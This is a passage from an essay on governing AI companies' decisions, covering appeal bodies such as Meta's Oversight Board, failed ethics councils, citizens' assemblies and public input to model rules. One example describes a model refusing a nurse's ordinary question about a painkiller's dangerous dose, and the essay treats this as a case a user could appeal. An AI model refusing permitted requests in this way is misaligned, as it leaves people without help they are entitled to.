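The entry on values should be specific enough for someone to disagree with it. "We balanced safety and innovation" is too vague because it would fit any of the three options. Objectors should be able to remain anonymous in the published version, and the company may need to delay publishing details of a security flaw. The company should still give the complete record to an outside reviewer before the launch, so that nobody can improve the stated reasons after seeing how the model performs.

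The reviewer can then check the record by asking the people who took part. For example, the reviewer might choose ten employees who worked on the model, ask each privately whether they objected, and compare their answers with the recorded dissents. If three remember objecting and the record contains no objections, the reviewer has found a fault in the procedure, even if the release caused no harm.

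## Setting up an appeal body that decides cases and gives reasons

An outside reviewer can publish the faults it finds in a company's decision record, but it can't require the company to change anything. An appeal body can replace the company's decision with its own, and people outside the company can bring cases to it. The best-known example at a technology company is the Oversight Board, which rules on what Meta allows people to post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

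### How Meta's Oversight Board works

The Oversight Board has 20 members from different countries and professions. People can appeal to it once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process (Oversight Board, 2024). They can challenge Meta's removal of their own post or its refusal to remove someone else's. Meta can also refer cases itself.

The Board hears a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives, according to *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. A committee of members selects difficult cases that could affect many other users. A panel of five members then examines each case, using answers from Meta and public comments, and a majority of the full Board must approve the result. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the Board, told Lawfare that members judge Meta's decisions against the company's own standards and international human rights law.

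Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a particular post, such as an order to take down a fake video, unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, such as its rule on fake videos. Meta must respond to those recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them.

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take its money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can stop adding to the trust. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts, and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's chairs, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that new money from Meta had secured the Board's work through 2028. Both accounts can be true, and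 in either case the Board has no guaranteed income after 2028.

### A fake video of a politician and the proportionality test

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic, apparently AI-generated video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the councillor and one other person reported the video and then appealed to Meta, but no human at the company looked at it. The other person then appealed to the Board.

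Meta reviewed the video after the Board took an interest in it, and decided to leave it up without a label. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Meta read the video as a claim about some refugees, while its rule on hateful conduct covers only claims about all or most of them. It also thought the video was meant as comedy and unlikely to seriously deceive the public.

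On 17 September 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision and ordered the company to remove the video. The Board often uses a proportionality test, a legal method for deciding whether a limit on one value, such as free expression, is justified. SMEX (2026), a digital rights group based in Beirut, lists its three parts as legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. The third part contains two separate questions, so the test has four steps. The Board's findings on the video fit them as follows:

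1. **Is there a clear rule?** People need to be able to tell in advance what a rule forbids. The majority found that the video accused refugees as a whole group of serious crimes, which Meta's rule prohibits. A minority thought the video was aimed at the councillor's supposed views instead. If Meta and some Board members could read the rule that way, an ordinary user might have done so too.
2. **Does the limit have a legitimate aim?** Protecting refugees from hatred is a legitimate aim under human rights law. Preventing falsehood for its own sake is not. In a case about a fake war video, the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) held that being misleading is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict AI-generated content.
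3. **Is the limit necessary?** It is unnecessary if a milder measure would achieve the same aim. A label could tell viewers that the councillor never said the words, but they would still hear the accusation against refugees. This helps to explain why the majority ordered removal for hate speech but would have required only a "High Risk AI" label if the sole problem had been misinformation.
4. **Does the limit gain more than it costs?** Removal protects refugees but also suppresses political speech. The minority who did not regard the video as hate speech wanted a higher bar for removing political speech. Another minority would have removed the video even as misinformation, because the harm was grave and Meta applies few AI labels in practice.

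The first three steps narrow the dispute, but the fourth still requires someone to weigh one value against another. Members who had seen the same video and evidence disagreed at this step. Critics doubt that such weighing is possible. In 1988 the US judge Antonin Scalia compared it to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Defenders can reply that somebody has to make the choice anyway, and that the test requires them to explain the limit's purpose and why a milder one would not achieve it.

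An AI company could use the same steps on a contested release. In the release example, the third step would rule out the 16-week delay, as the dominance rule did. At the fourth step, the company would still have to weigh the eight-week delay against an immediate release.

### How much the Board has changed

The Board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both Board members, in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, but the Board's website lists 60% as implemented or in progress. Some of the difference may come from partial adoption, which can mean a major change or a small one. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

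In 2023 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's original decision in about nine out of ten cases it heard. That figure doesn't measure Meta's overall error rate, because the Board looks for doubtful decisions and Meta often admits a mistake as soon as the Board asks about it.

The Board has less influence when Meta wants to change its policies. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on discussing immigration and gender identity. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported that the Board criticised the company in April for announcing the changes "hastily", but by then they had been in place for three months. The Board offers a real remedy to users whose posts Meta wrongly removed, but when people object to a rule, it is closer to an influential adviser.

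### The Board's open letter to AI companies

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board addressed an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), to the companies building AI. According to a Chinese news report, 新浪财经's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), three of its demands are that an oversight body be independent of the companies it oversees, have a diverse membership, and not work in isolation. An essay in Just Security describes one way to meet the last demand, which is to have oversight boards, civil society groups, academic laboratories and user councils each watch the companies from a different position.

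Yoshino and Lemos had published a more detailed design in July. They want AI companies to set up bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without good cause. The funding would be irrevocable. The company would have to respond publicly to every decision and recommendation, and everyone would know which were binding.

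The Board stands to gain from this proposal. It depends on one company, Meta, which is reducing the Board's budget, and AI companies could provide new work and new money. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reports that the Board had taken formal steps towards working with other companies, but that Meta had so far declined to agree. The proposal may still be right, and few other people have experience of running such a body. But the Board's interest is a reason to check its claims of success against other evidence, and to ask whether an AI company needs this particular board or just a similar one.

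Some AI companies had privately signalled before the letter that they were open to working with the Board, according to AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. There is no public sign that any of them has since agreed to accept binding rulings. Their public plans concern testing. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September they would welcome outside evaluators. Both companies were also talking with Google about an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Evaluators can establish what a model does, but someone who thinks the company drew the wrong conclusion from their results would still have nowhere to appeal.

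The Board was one of many groups asking for oversight at the time. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four other open letters from 2026. All four treated independent oversight as essential, but few people had signed more than one. Pielemeier saw the lack of shared signatories as a sign of poor coordination, which could make it easier for companies to choose whichever form of oversight suits them.

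### Two advisory bodies that failed

Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and discuss issues such as facial recognition. One of them was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

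Any group of eight people would have left out someone's views, so the choice of members was not the main problem. Google had not explained how it picked them, and had given them no power that might have made the disagreement worth working through. Staff who objected to a member had no procedure for challenging the appointment, so they organised a petition. A defender of the council could fairly say that including a prominent conservative was an attempt at the diversity people now ask of oversight bodies. This suggests that a company should agree on the method of appointment before it announces any names.

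Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that began work in 2018. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board spent months considering a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser, and voted eight to four against it. That May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Days later, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader plan than the one the board had just rejected. The chief executive paused the project after a public outcry, but nine members, a majority of the board, still resigned.

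Axon's board could investigate, vote and give reasons, but its decisions were not binding. Its earlier success on facial recognition had not shown whether it could overrule the company, because Axon had been willing to agree. That success did not last, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition.

The table applies the five questions to all three bodies.

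| Question | Oversight Board | Google's council | Axon's ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may bring a dispute? | Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals, and Meta | No route for staff or the public | Mainly the company, which brought products for review |
| Who decides? | A panel, with approval by the full Board | Google, after hearing the council | Axon, after a vote of the board |
| By what standard? | Meta's rules and human rights law | Google's broad AI principles | The board's own ethical principles |
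| With what binding effect? | Binding on the post, advisory on the rules | None | None |
| Who can review the decision? | No further appeal within the system | Nobody | Nobody |

The Oversight Board is weakest on the last question, because a user who loses there can't appeal to a second panel, although the published reasons at least let outsiders criticise the ruling. Axon could have strengthened its board without giving up the final decision, for example by promising to wait 30 days and publish its reasons before acting against a majority vote. The Uvalde announcement would then have broken a specific promise.

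### Fuller's objection in three kinds of dispute

An AI company may face disputes that no appeal body could handle well. The main reason to think so is Lon Fuller's argument about polycentric problems, in which each decision changes many others. One of his examples is assigning football players to positions. A judge couldn't settle this by hearing each player's claim in turn, because moving one player changes the best position for the others.

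Fuller described what tends to happen when someone tries to adjudicate such a problem anyway. The ruling may have unexpected effects and prove unworkable. The judge may drop the normal procedure, trying out solutions in private and consulting people who were not at the hearing. Or the judge may redefine the problem as something a hearing can settle and leave the real problem unaddressed.

A user's appeal against a refusal is the easiest case. Suppose a nurse asks a model what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, and the model refuses because the question could also come from someone planning self-harm. The only issue is whether the refusal followed the company's policy, and both the nurse and the company can give evidence about it. The remedy needs more care. Meta can restore one post without affecting any other, but retraining a model to answer the nurse could change its answers to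 other people, including those the refusal was meant to protect. An appeal body could avoid this by ordering the company to verify that she is a nurse and give her access to a less restricted version.

Individual appeals can also miss a harmful pattern. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found some of them significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression. A user who received one evasive answer about a ruler could not know this. In *Meta's Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge*, Bhattacharya reports that Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, doubts whether even the Board has the capacity and regional reach to identify systemic harms at scale. An appeal body for AI would need the power to open its own investigations and the money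 to pay for the tests.

A general rule on what a model may say is harder to adjudicate. If a company lets its model criticise a ruler in a country where this is illegal, users there get franker answers, but the government might arrest local staff or block the service for everyone. A stricter rule protects the staff and the service but restricts political speech. Many of the people affected would not be at a hearing about one user's complaint. The Oversight Board gives orders on posts and advice on rules, which fits Fuller's argument well. When the Board advises on a rule, it can collect comments from people who are not parties to a case and leave Meta to work out the details.

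The decision to release a model is harder still. A delay takes testers away from the next model, leaves customers without a product they may have planned around, and gives competitors time to release their own. An appeal body that ordered an eight-week delay might not learn of these effects until afterwards. It would also be tempted to consider only whether the model met the company's published threshold, because the parties can bring evidence about that, even when the objectors' complaint is that the threshold allows too much harm.

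### Precedent, narrow rulings and expert panels

One reply to Fuller is that a body can handle a complex problem through a series of small decisions. Each ruling becomes a precedent for similar cases, and later panels can correct it if it has bad effects. Courts have developed large areas of law this way, and the method has the same strengths and weaknesses as casuistry inside a company.

Precedent works only if the company applies it to cases that never reach the appeal body. In March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have put a "High Risk AI" label on the fake war video, which claimed to show destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. Two months later Meta decided that the video of the Scottish councillor needed no label. Meta could argue that the cases differed, because it thought the second video was a joke, but the Board's majority disagreed. By then the Board was calling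 Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). Requiring a company to report, some months after each ruling, how it has treated similar cases could reduce this problem.

Narrow rulings are a more promising reply for release decisions. The appeal body would decide a question that the parties can argue about, such as whether the company followed its own policy, whether the evidence supports a particular claim in the safety case, or whether the person who made the decision had a conflict of interest. It would not choose a launch date. If it ruled against the company, it would send the decision back for the company to make again. The executives would still have to coordinate testers, customers and computing power, but they could not rely on the reason the body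 had rejected.

The company might then make the same decision with better reasons. This is sometimes right, since the first decision may have been sound but badly explained. But a narrow ruling does not answer objectors who dispute the threshold itself. They would need a separate way to challenge the rule and get an advisory opinion, and it should be open before any particular model depends on the outcome.

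Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal hears cases in panels of three, which can include economists or accountants alongside a lawyer. An AI appeal body could similarly add a security specialist to a panel on cyberattacks, because an expert is more likely to foresee the technical side effects of a ruling. But Fuller's objection was partly about participation, and a security specialist can't speak for patients who would lose access to a useful model. Experts may also share the assumptions of the industry most of them have worked in.

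Together, these replies answer Fuller's objection well for individual appeals and fairly well for checks on whether a company followed its own rules. They don't show that an appeal body should decide when to release a model.

### Appointment, funding, information and time

**Appointment.** Meta chose the Oversight Board's first chairs, who helped it choose the other founding members. The Board has since led the selection of new members. A founding company will usually have some influence over appointments, but it can limit this by letting outside organisations nominate some members. Fixed terms matter as much as the original choice, because a member who hopes for reappointment by the company has a reason to avoid annoying it. A single long term is therefore safer than several short ones.

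An irrevocable trust protects members from punishment for one ruling, but the Board's present difficulties show that it does not protect the institution once the money runs out. Meta is the trust's only contributor, and the essay in Just Security proposes a fund that the whole industry would support. With several contributors, no single company could close the body by leaving, though the companies might still prefer a lenient body. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this concern about private organisations that certify AI companies, which the developers would typically select and pay themselves. The safest arrangement is for each company to commit for many years to a fee it can't reduce, and to have no choice of which panel hears its cases.

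**Access to information.** An appeal body can prompt a company to act by asking questions. Six users had reported the war video without result, but after the Board asked Meta about the page that had posted it, the company investigated and disabled three accounts linked to the page. The Board depends on honest answers, though. In 2021 it said that Facebook, as Meta was then called, had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. An AI appeal body should be able to see test results and internal objections, question the staff who produced them, and say publicly when the company refuses.

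**Deadlines.** The Oversight Board selected the councillor's case on 21 May 2026 and decided it on 17 September, according to its *Public Comments Portal* (2026). The decision took 17 weeks, and the video had already been online for about six months. Time for public comments improves a ruling that will guide later cases, but 17 weeks is far too long for a decision about a contested AI release. The Board has worked faster in urgent cases, deciding two about the war between Israel and Hamas in under two weeks in December 2023. An AI appeal body could use a fast procedure for narrow questions about a release and a slower one for general rules.

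An appeal body also needs a rule for what happens while it deliberates. Under Meta's cross-check program, a post that the company had already identified as breaking its rules could stay up for days during the extra review. The Oversight Board's *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* notes that such content spreads most widely and does the most harm during this time. The Board recommended taking such posts down before the extra review.

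For an AI model, the best default during an appeal depends on which mistake the company could undo. A panel might let a limited release to vetted customers continue, but stop the company from publishing the model's weights. Objectors could abuse this power by appealing against every launch. In the release example, a two-week delay would cost about $10m, at $5m a week. The panel should therefore order a delay only if the objector identifies a specific fault in the decision and the possible harm is irreversible. The order should also expire on a fixed date unless the panel renews it with written reasons.

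## Giving the public a part in value decisions

An appeal body applies a company's rules to a particular case, so it can do little for people who think the rules themselves accept too much risk. Those people need a part in writing the rules. Companies and governments have run many exercises to involve the public in this, but most have kept the important choices for themselves.

### Four powers that the public can have

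A sponsor can give the public any of four powers:

- **Consultation.** People give their views, and the sponsor is free to ignore them.
- **Setting the question.** People choose what the exercise will discuss.
- **Decision.** The sponsor has to carry out what people choose.
- **Contestation.** People can challenge a decision afterwards and have it changed.

Governments have sometimes granted one of these powers without the others. In German-speaking Belgium, a permanent council of 24 residents chooses the topics for citizens' assemblies. Parliament must respond to each assembly's recommendations, but it makes the final decision. In British Columbia, the provincial government chose the question in 2004, when it asked an assembly of about 160 people whether to change the voting system. It promised a referendum on any new system the assembly proposed, but kept part of the power to decide by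 requiring 60% support. Almost 58% of voters supported the proposal in 2005, so the old system stayed.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group randomly selected to reflect the wider population that explores an issue and recommends policy, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* puts the number of such deliberative exercises worldwide at more than 1,000. Polls are cheaper, but Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that they give only a broad indication of how the public would judge a particular proposal. An assembly is meant to show what people think after they have studied and debated the subject.

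EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that a Swiss university held over two weekends in November 2025. The usual steps are as follows:

1. **Random selection.** The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who completed a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by lot, after adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.
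2. **Briefing.** Members spent the first day learning about AI. They also agreed on rules for their discussions, such as balanced speaking time.
3. **Deliberation.** They chose five issues themselves, including the role of the state and the future of work, and set two objectives for each.
4. **Vote.** They drafted and approved 20 proposals, one of which was for a federal AI office.
5. **Response.** The sponsor explains publicly which proposals it accepts and why it rejects the rest. A university can't promise this on a government's behalf, so the Swiss members could only hope for a good reception.

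About one in 40 people who received a letter volunteered. Volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a university education (49% against 44%) and less likely to be on the political right. The weighted draw lowered the share of graduates to 37.5%, but it could not correct for things the questionnaire didn't measure.

The sponsor's response is the step that most often disappoints members of a citizens' assembly. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and the government weakened many others. In 2021 members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A sponsor would do better to make a smaller promise that it can keep, such as a written answer to every proposal within 60 days.

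### Experiments before 2025

Companies started the best-known experiments with public input on AI. Landemore reviews several of them in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She is well informed but not neutral, because she designs citizens' assemblies and advised one of the programmes.

In 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people, on questions about generative AI such as how long a chatbot should keep users' data.

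OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which began in 2023, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid each to build a prototype for collecting the public's views. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks the results fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

Anthropic went further in the same year, with a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on possible rules for a chatbot and could add their own. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, turned the most popular rules into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. In some areas the resulting model was less biased than one Anthropic trained on its own principles. Landemore treats this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. But the public's list put more emphasis on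 impartiality, which Anthropic's staff could have added themselves, so the improvement may have come from the content of the rules rather than from who wrote them.

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of the "Habermas Machine", a language model that drafts statements a whole group might endorse. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, the model drafted a group statement, and it revised the draft after members criticised it. Members preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But members exchanged views only through the model, and their answers had no effect on any policy. The study therefore tested how well a model can draft a compromise, but not whether people would accept one that left them worse off.

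### What happened in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers using the Model Spec, the company's rules for model behavior. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

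Participants never read the rules, so the 80% figure does not mean that 80% of people approved of them. The model that applied the rules had also been trained on earlier data about human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. OpenAI's staff and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes but did not check the proposals with participants. An internal review then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI lists most of these limits and also acknowledges that participants judged each answer in isolation, so someone could favour more permissive rules on erotica without having to consider children's safety.

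Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to get from it. In January 2026, at least a month later, it published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the constitution with help from the model and some outside experts, but without public input.

Governments have asked the public narrower questions. Snohomish County, in Washington state, asked 40 randomly selected residents how the county government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

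| Exercise | Who chose the question | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forums, 2022–2024 | Meta | Meta kept the decision, and outsiders can't easily trace the forums' effect |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and CIP, though participants could add rules | Anthropic added one principle, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution in 2024 |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI set the theme | OpenAI set up a team to continue the work |
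| Habermas Machine, 2024 | The researchers | No policy depended on it |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI, which selected the prompts | OpenAI adopted the changes it chose to |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Anthropic | No public commitment to act on the answers |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | The university chose AI, and members chose the issues | 20 proposals, with no formal duty on anyone to respond |
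| Snohomish County | The county | 35 recommendations to the county |

There is no public sign that any of these results bound a company or a government. More assemblies may follow. The Brussels region planned one on responsible digital technology for autumn 2026, with about 65 residents, according to Hannaert's *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (2026). In December 2025, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee was still recommending one six months later, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

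### Seeking agreement or keeping the conflict going

Two schools of democratic theory disagree about what should happen next if, for example, 30 members of an assembly vote for a strict limit on the harm a model may cause and 10 vote against it.

Deliberative democrats draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and informed discussion. Participants should persuade each other with reasons, not with money or status. Real discussions run out of time, so Habermas accepted majority votes, provided the minority could reopen the argument later. On this view, the 30 should first find out why the ten object. If the ten are worried about patients who need the model, the assembly might agree on a strict limit with early access for hospitals.

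The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks that every consensus excludes somebody, and that calling it reasonable hides the exclusion. Her position, known as agonism, is that institutions should turn enemies into adversaries, who keep fighting for their own views but accept their opponents' right to do the same. In her view, the assembly may still adopt the limit, but everyone should treat it as a temporary victory that the ten can try to reverse.

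A deliberative democrat would hold one assembly with neutral facilitators and a shared report. An agonist would instead fund several permanent groups with opposing aims, such as one for patients who want early access and one for hospitals that fear cyberattacks. Each group could publish its dissent, and the rules would come up for renewal on a fixed date.

*Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes a design in which communities write their own sets of values for AI systems. Users choose which set applies, and a minority that loses an argument can split off and write its own. Like the community customisation described earlier, this works better for setting a model's tone than for deciding whether to release it. The design depends on shared rules that no community may break, such as respect for human rights, and Mayer wants a broad democratic process to establish them. An agonist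 would expect the same conflict over values to reappear in that process.

The evidence supports part of each position. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) had 28 Montréal residents rate street images and discuss them in small groups. Discussion increased agreement on some criteria but left disagreement on others. Suppressing disagreement can also make a system less accurate. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) explain that developers who label data by majority vote can discard the views of the people who know most about a subject. For example, some models have wrongly marked posts in African American English as toxic.

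A company eventually has to release a model or hold it back. The deliberative method is better for making that decision, because permanent argument gives the company no way to choose. The agonists are right that someone may have lost unfairly, so the company also needs to publish dissents and let people reopen the question. Many recent deliberative theorists would accept this, since they aim to clarify disagreement more than to remove it.

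### What people need in order to contest a decision

Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that company-run deliberation makes this second part too difficult, because a company can leave the most contested subjects off the agenda and then decide which recommendations are feasible. They identify three conditions under which the public could challenge a company's decisions.

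People need to be able to organise because most existing appeals are for individuals, such as a user whose post a platform removed, while many harms from AI are spread thinly over large numbers of people. Class actions help only when the law already recognises the harm. Cohen and Suzor therefore want public-interest groups to help write and enforce rules, with access based on published criteria rather than invitations. They cite Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare, as a case where pressure succeeded. It took individual complaints, a social media campaign, a whistleblower, lawsuits and several official inquiries to expose the scheme.

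Power also has to be divided. If one body can overrule another, it has little reason to explain itself, and Cohen and Suzor think this happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. They prefer many partly independent people who check each other. In a drug company, for example, the chief executive might have to personally sign off before a production manager can ignore a quality manager's warning. The people doing the checking need protection from arbitrary dismissal and must have no financial interest in the result.

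The last condition is that the public has information the company doesn't control. Even honest disclosure can steer attention. For example, there is evidence that the contents of platforms' political advertising archives influenced what journalists covered during elections. Cohen and Suzor suggest published audits, a public database where anyone can report an AI incident, and a right to request documents from companies.

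Each condition depends on the others. In the release example, an association of hospitals could organise a challenge, but without the test results it would have nothing specific to say, and without an independent body to hear the challenge, the company could ignore it. Cohen and Suzor offer their proposals as a starting point for experiments, so there is not yet much evidence of how well the conditions work together. The arrangement also favours wealthy groups, which organise more easily than poor ones, and a rival company could fund an association to challenge a launch. Public funding and a duty to disclose donors would reduce these problems.

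### Objections to public decisions about AI

Many members will know little about AI when they arrive. In the Swiss survey, 53% of respondents said they were not very familiar or not at all familiar with it. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) argues that members can question experts, and that randomly selected groups have made good decisions on technical subjects. It cites the work of Sciencewise, a publicly funded body in Britain. This is convincing for questions about values, but whoever picks the experts can influence the answer, so opposing sides should each choose some of the experts.

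An assembly of 40 can also get the public's view wrong by chance. If 55% of the population would support a delay after studying the issue, a purely random sample of 40 people has about a one in five chance of having a majority against the delay, and a one in ten chance of a tie. A two-thirds rule gives more protection, because if the public were evenly split, 27 or more of the 40 would favour a delay only about 2% of the time. These calculations ignore volunteer bias and members' influence on each other, so a cautious sponsor would hold two or three separate assemblies and see whether they agree.

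People who weren't selected for an assembly may not accept its result, even if the sample is good. When CIP asked people how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 8.4% wanted another person to decide on their behalf, yet an assembly's members decide on behalf of everyone who wasn't selected. British Columbia addressed this by holding a referendum, but referendums are slow and expensive.

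Past experiments best support the objection that the sponsor keeps control. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* finds that AI companies have kept control of the agenda, treated the results as advice and sometimes filtered out people who knew nothing about AI. A company could pay an independent organiser in advance and let members add their own questions. In the Swiss survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so a university might be a more credible host.

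Assemblies are slow, while companies release new models every few months. Landemore proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through the companies' own chatbots, which could produce draft principles within months. People would then improve the draft in online discussions, and later in national assemblies and a global one. The first stage is the weakest part of this plan. A model that summarises everyone's views could distort them, and Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries it examined. In CIP's survey, only 13.5% of people would base new rules on common ground that an AI had identified. Weinberg (2026) adds that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

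A simpler solution is to hold the assembly before any particular model is ready. Its members can then take several months to set a limit, which the company can apply in a day. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* also suggests that slowing decisions slightly may help, because it leaves time to consider safety.

Some information is too dangerous to share with a panel of 40 members of the public. If testers find that a model can help someone make a weapon, a leaked report could do the same. Panel members can work from a summary instead, because choosing an acceptable level of harm requires knowing how likely and how severe the harm is, but not how to cause it. At least one independent evaluator should see the full results and confirm that the summary is fair, so that members don't have to rely only on whoever wrote it.

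The hardest objection is that a majority may accept risks that fall on other people. An assembly in a country with well-defended hospitals might approve a model that helps criminals attack hospitals elsewhere. Giving more weight to people with strong feelings would not necessarily help because, as Cohen and Suzor point out, a majority can feel strongly too. Minimum protections that no vote can weaken would help, as would seats for the people most at risk and a right for outsiders to contest the result. None of these measures would represent people not yet born. But executives who decide alone also impose risks on others, usually without consulting any of them.

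### Dividing up the release decision

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. They can't manage an emergency, but they can decide in advance what officials may do in one. The table applies this division of tasks to a release.

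| Part of the decision | What a public body could do | Who does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level of risk | Set it before a model is ready | Experts explain what each level would mean |
| Strength of the evidence | Say how sure the company must be | Testers design tests that could provide it |
| Who gets access | Set priorities, such as hospitals first | The company applies them to its customers |
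| Reading the test results | Nothing | Company testers and outside evaluators |
| Launch date | Nothing, if the model is within the limits | Executives |
| Emergencies | Set limits on what the company may do | Staff act within the limits |
| Review afterwards | Judge whether the company kept to the rules | An appeal body or a court orders any remedy |

Suppose an assembly adopts the limit of 6 on worst-case harm suggested earlier. The eight-week delay meets that limit with a score of 4, but the testers might be unsure and report that the score could be anywhere from 3 to 7. The company could then launch after eight weeks if it may rely on its best estimate, but not if it has to be nearly certain of meeting the limit. If the assembly doesn't say how much evidence it requires, it leaves part of the value decision to the testers.

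The limit would also need to be partly binding. A company could promise in its safety policy to follow the limit for two years, and to publish its reasons at least 30 days before any launch that departs from it. The assembly would then have more power than in any of the experiments above, although the company could still break its promise and an elected government could still overrule both.

A public limit might make it easier for companies to slow down. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare the race between AI developers to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but each will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Outside evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to its limits, but a rival has little reason to trust limits that the company set for itself. Landemore and Tang think a global assembly, independent of companies and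 governments, could assure each company that the others will slow down too. This works only if each company would prefer a shared slowdown to winning the race. A company that would rather win, whatever its rivals do, would stop only under a legal order.

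## Using regulators and courts as the outside authority

Most of the limits described so far hold only while a company keeps its promises. A regulator or court can stop a company that has made no promises, and can punish one that ignores an order. But officials and judges are slower than a company's own committee and know less about its models, so they should not handle every dispute.

### When a dispute has to leave the company

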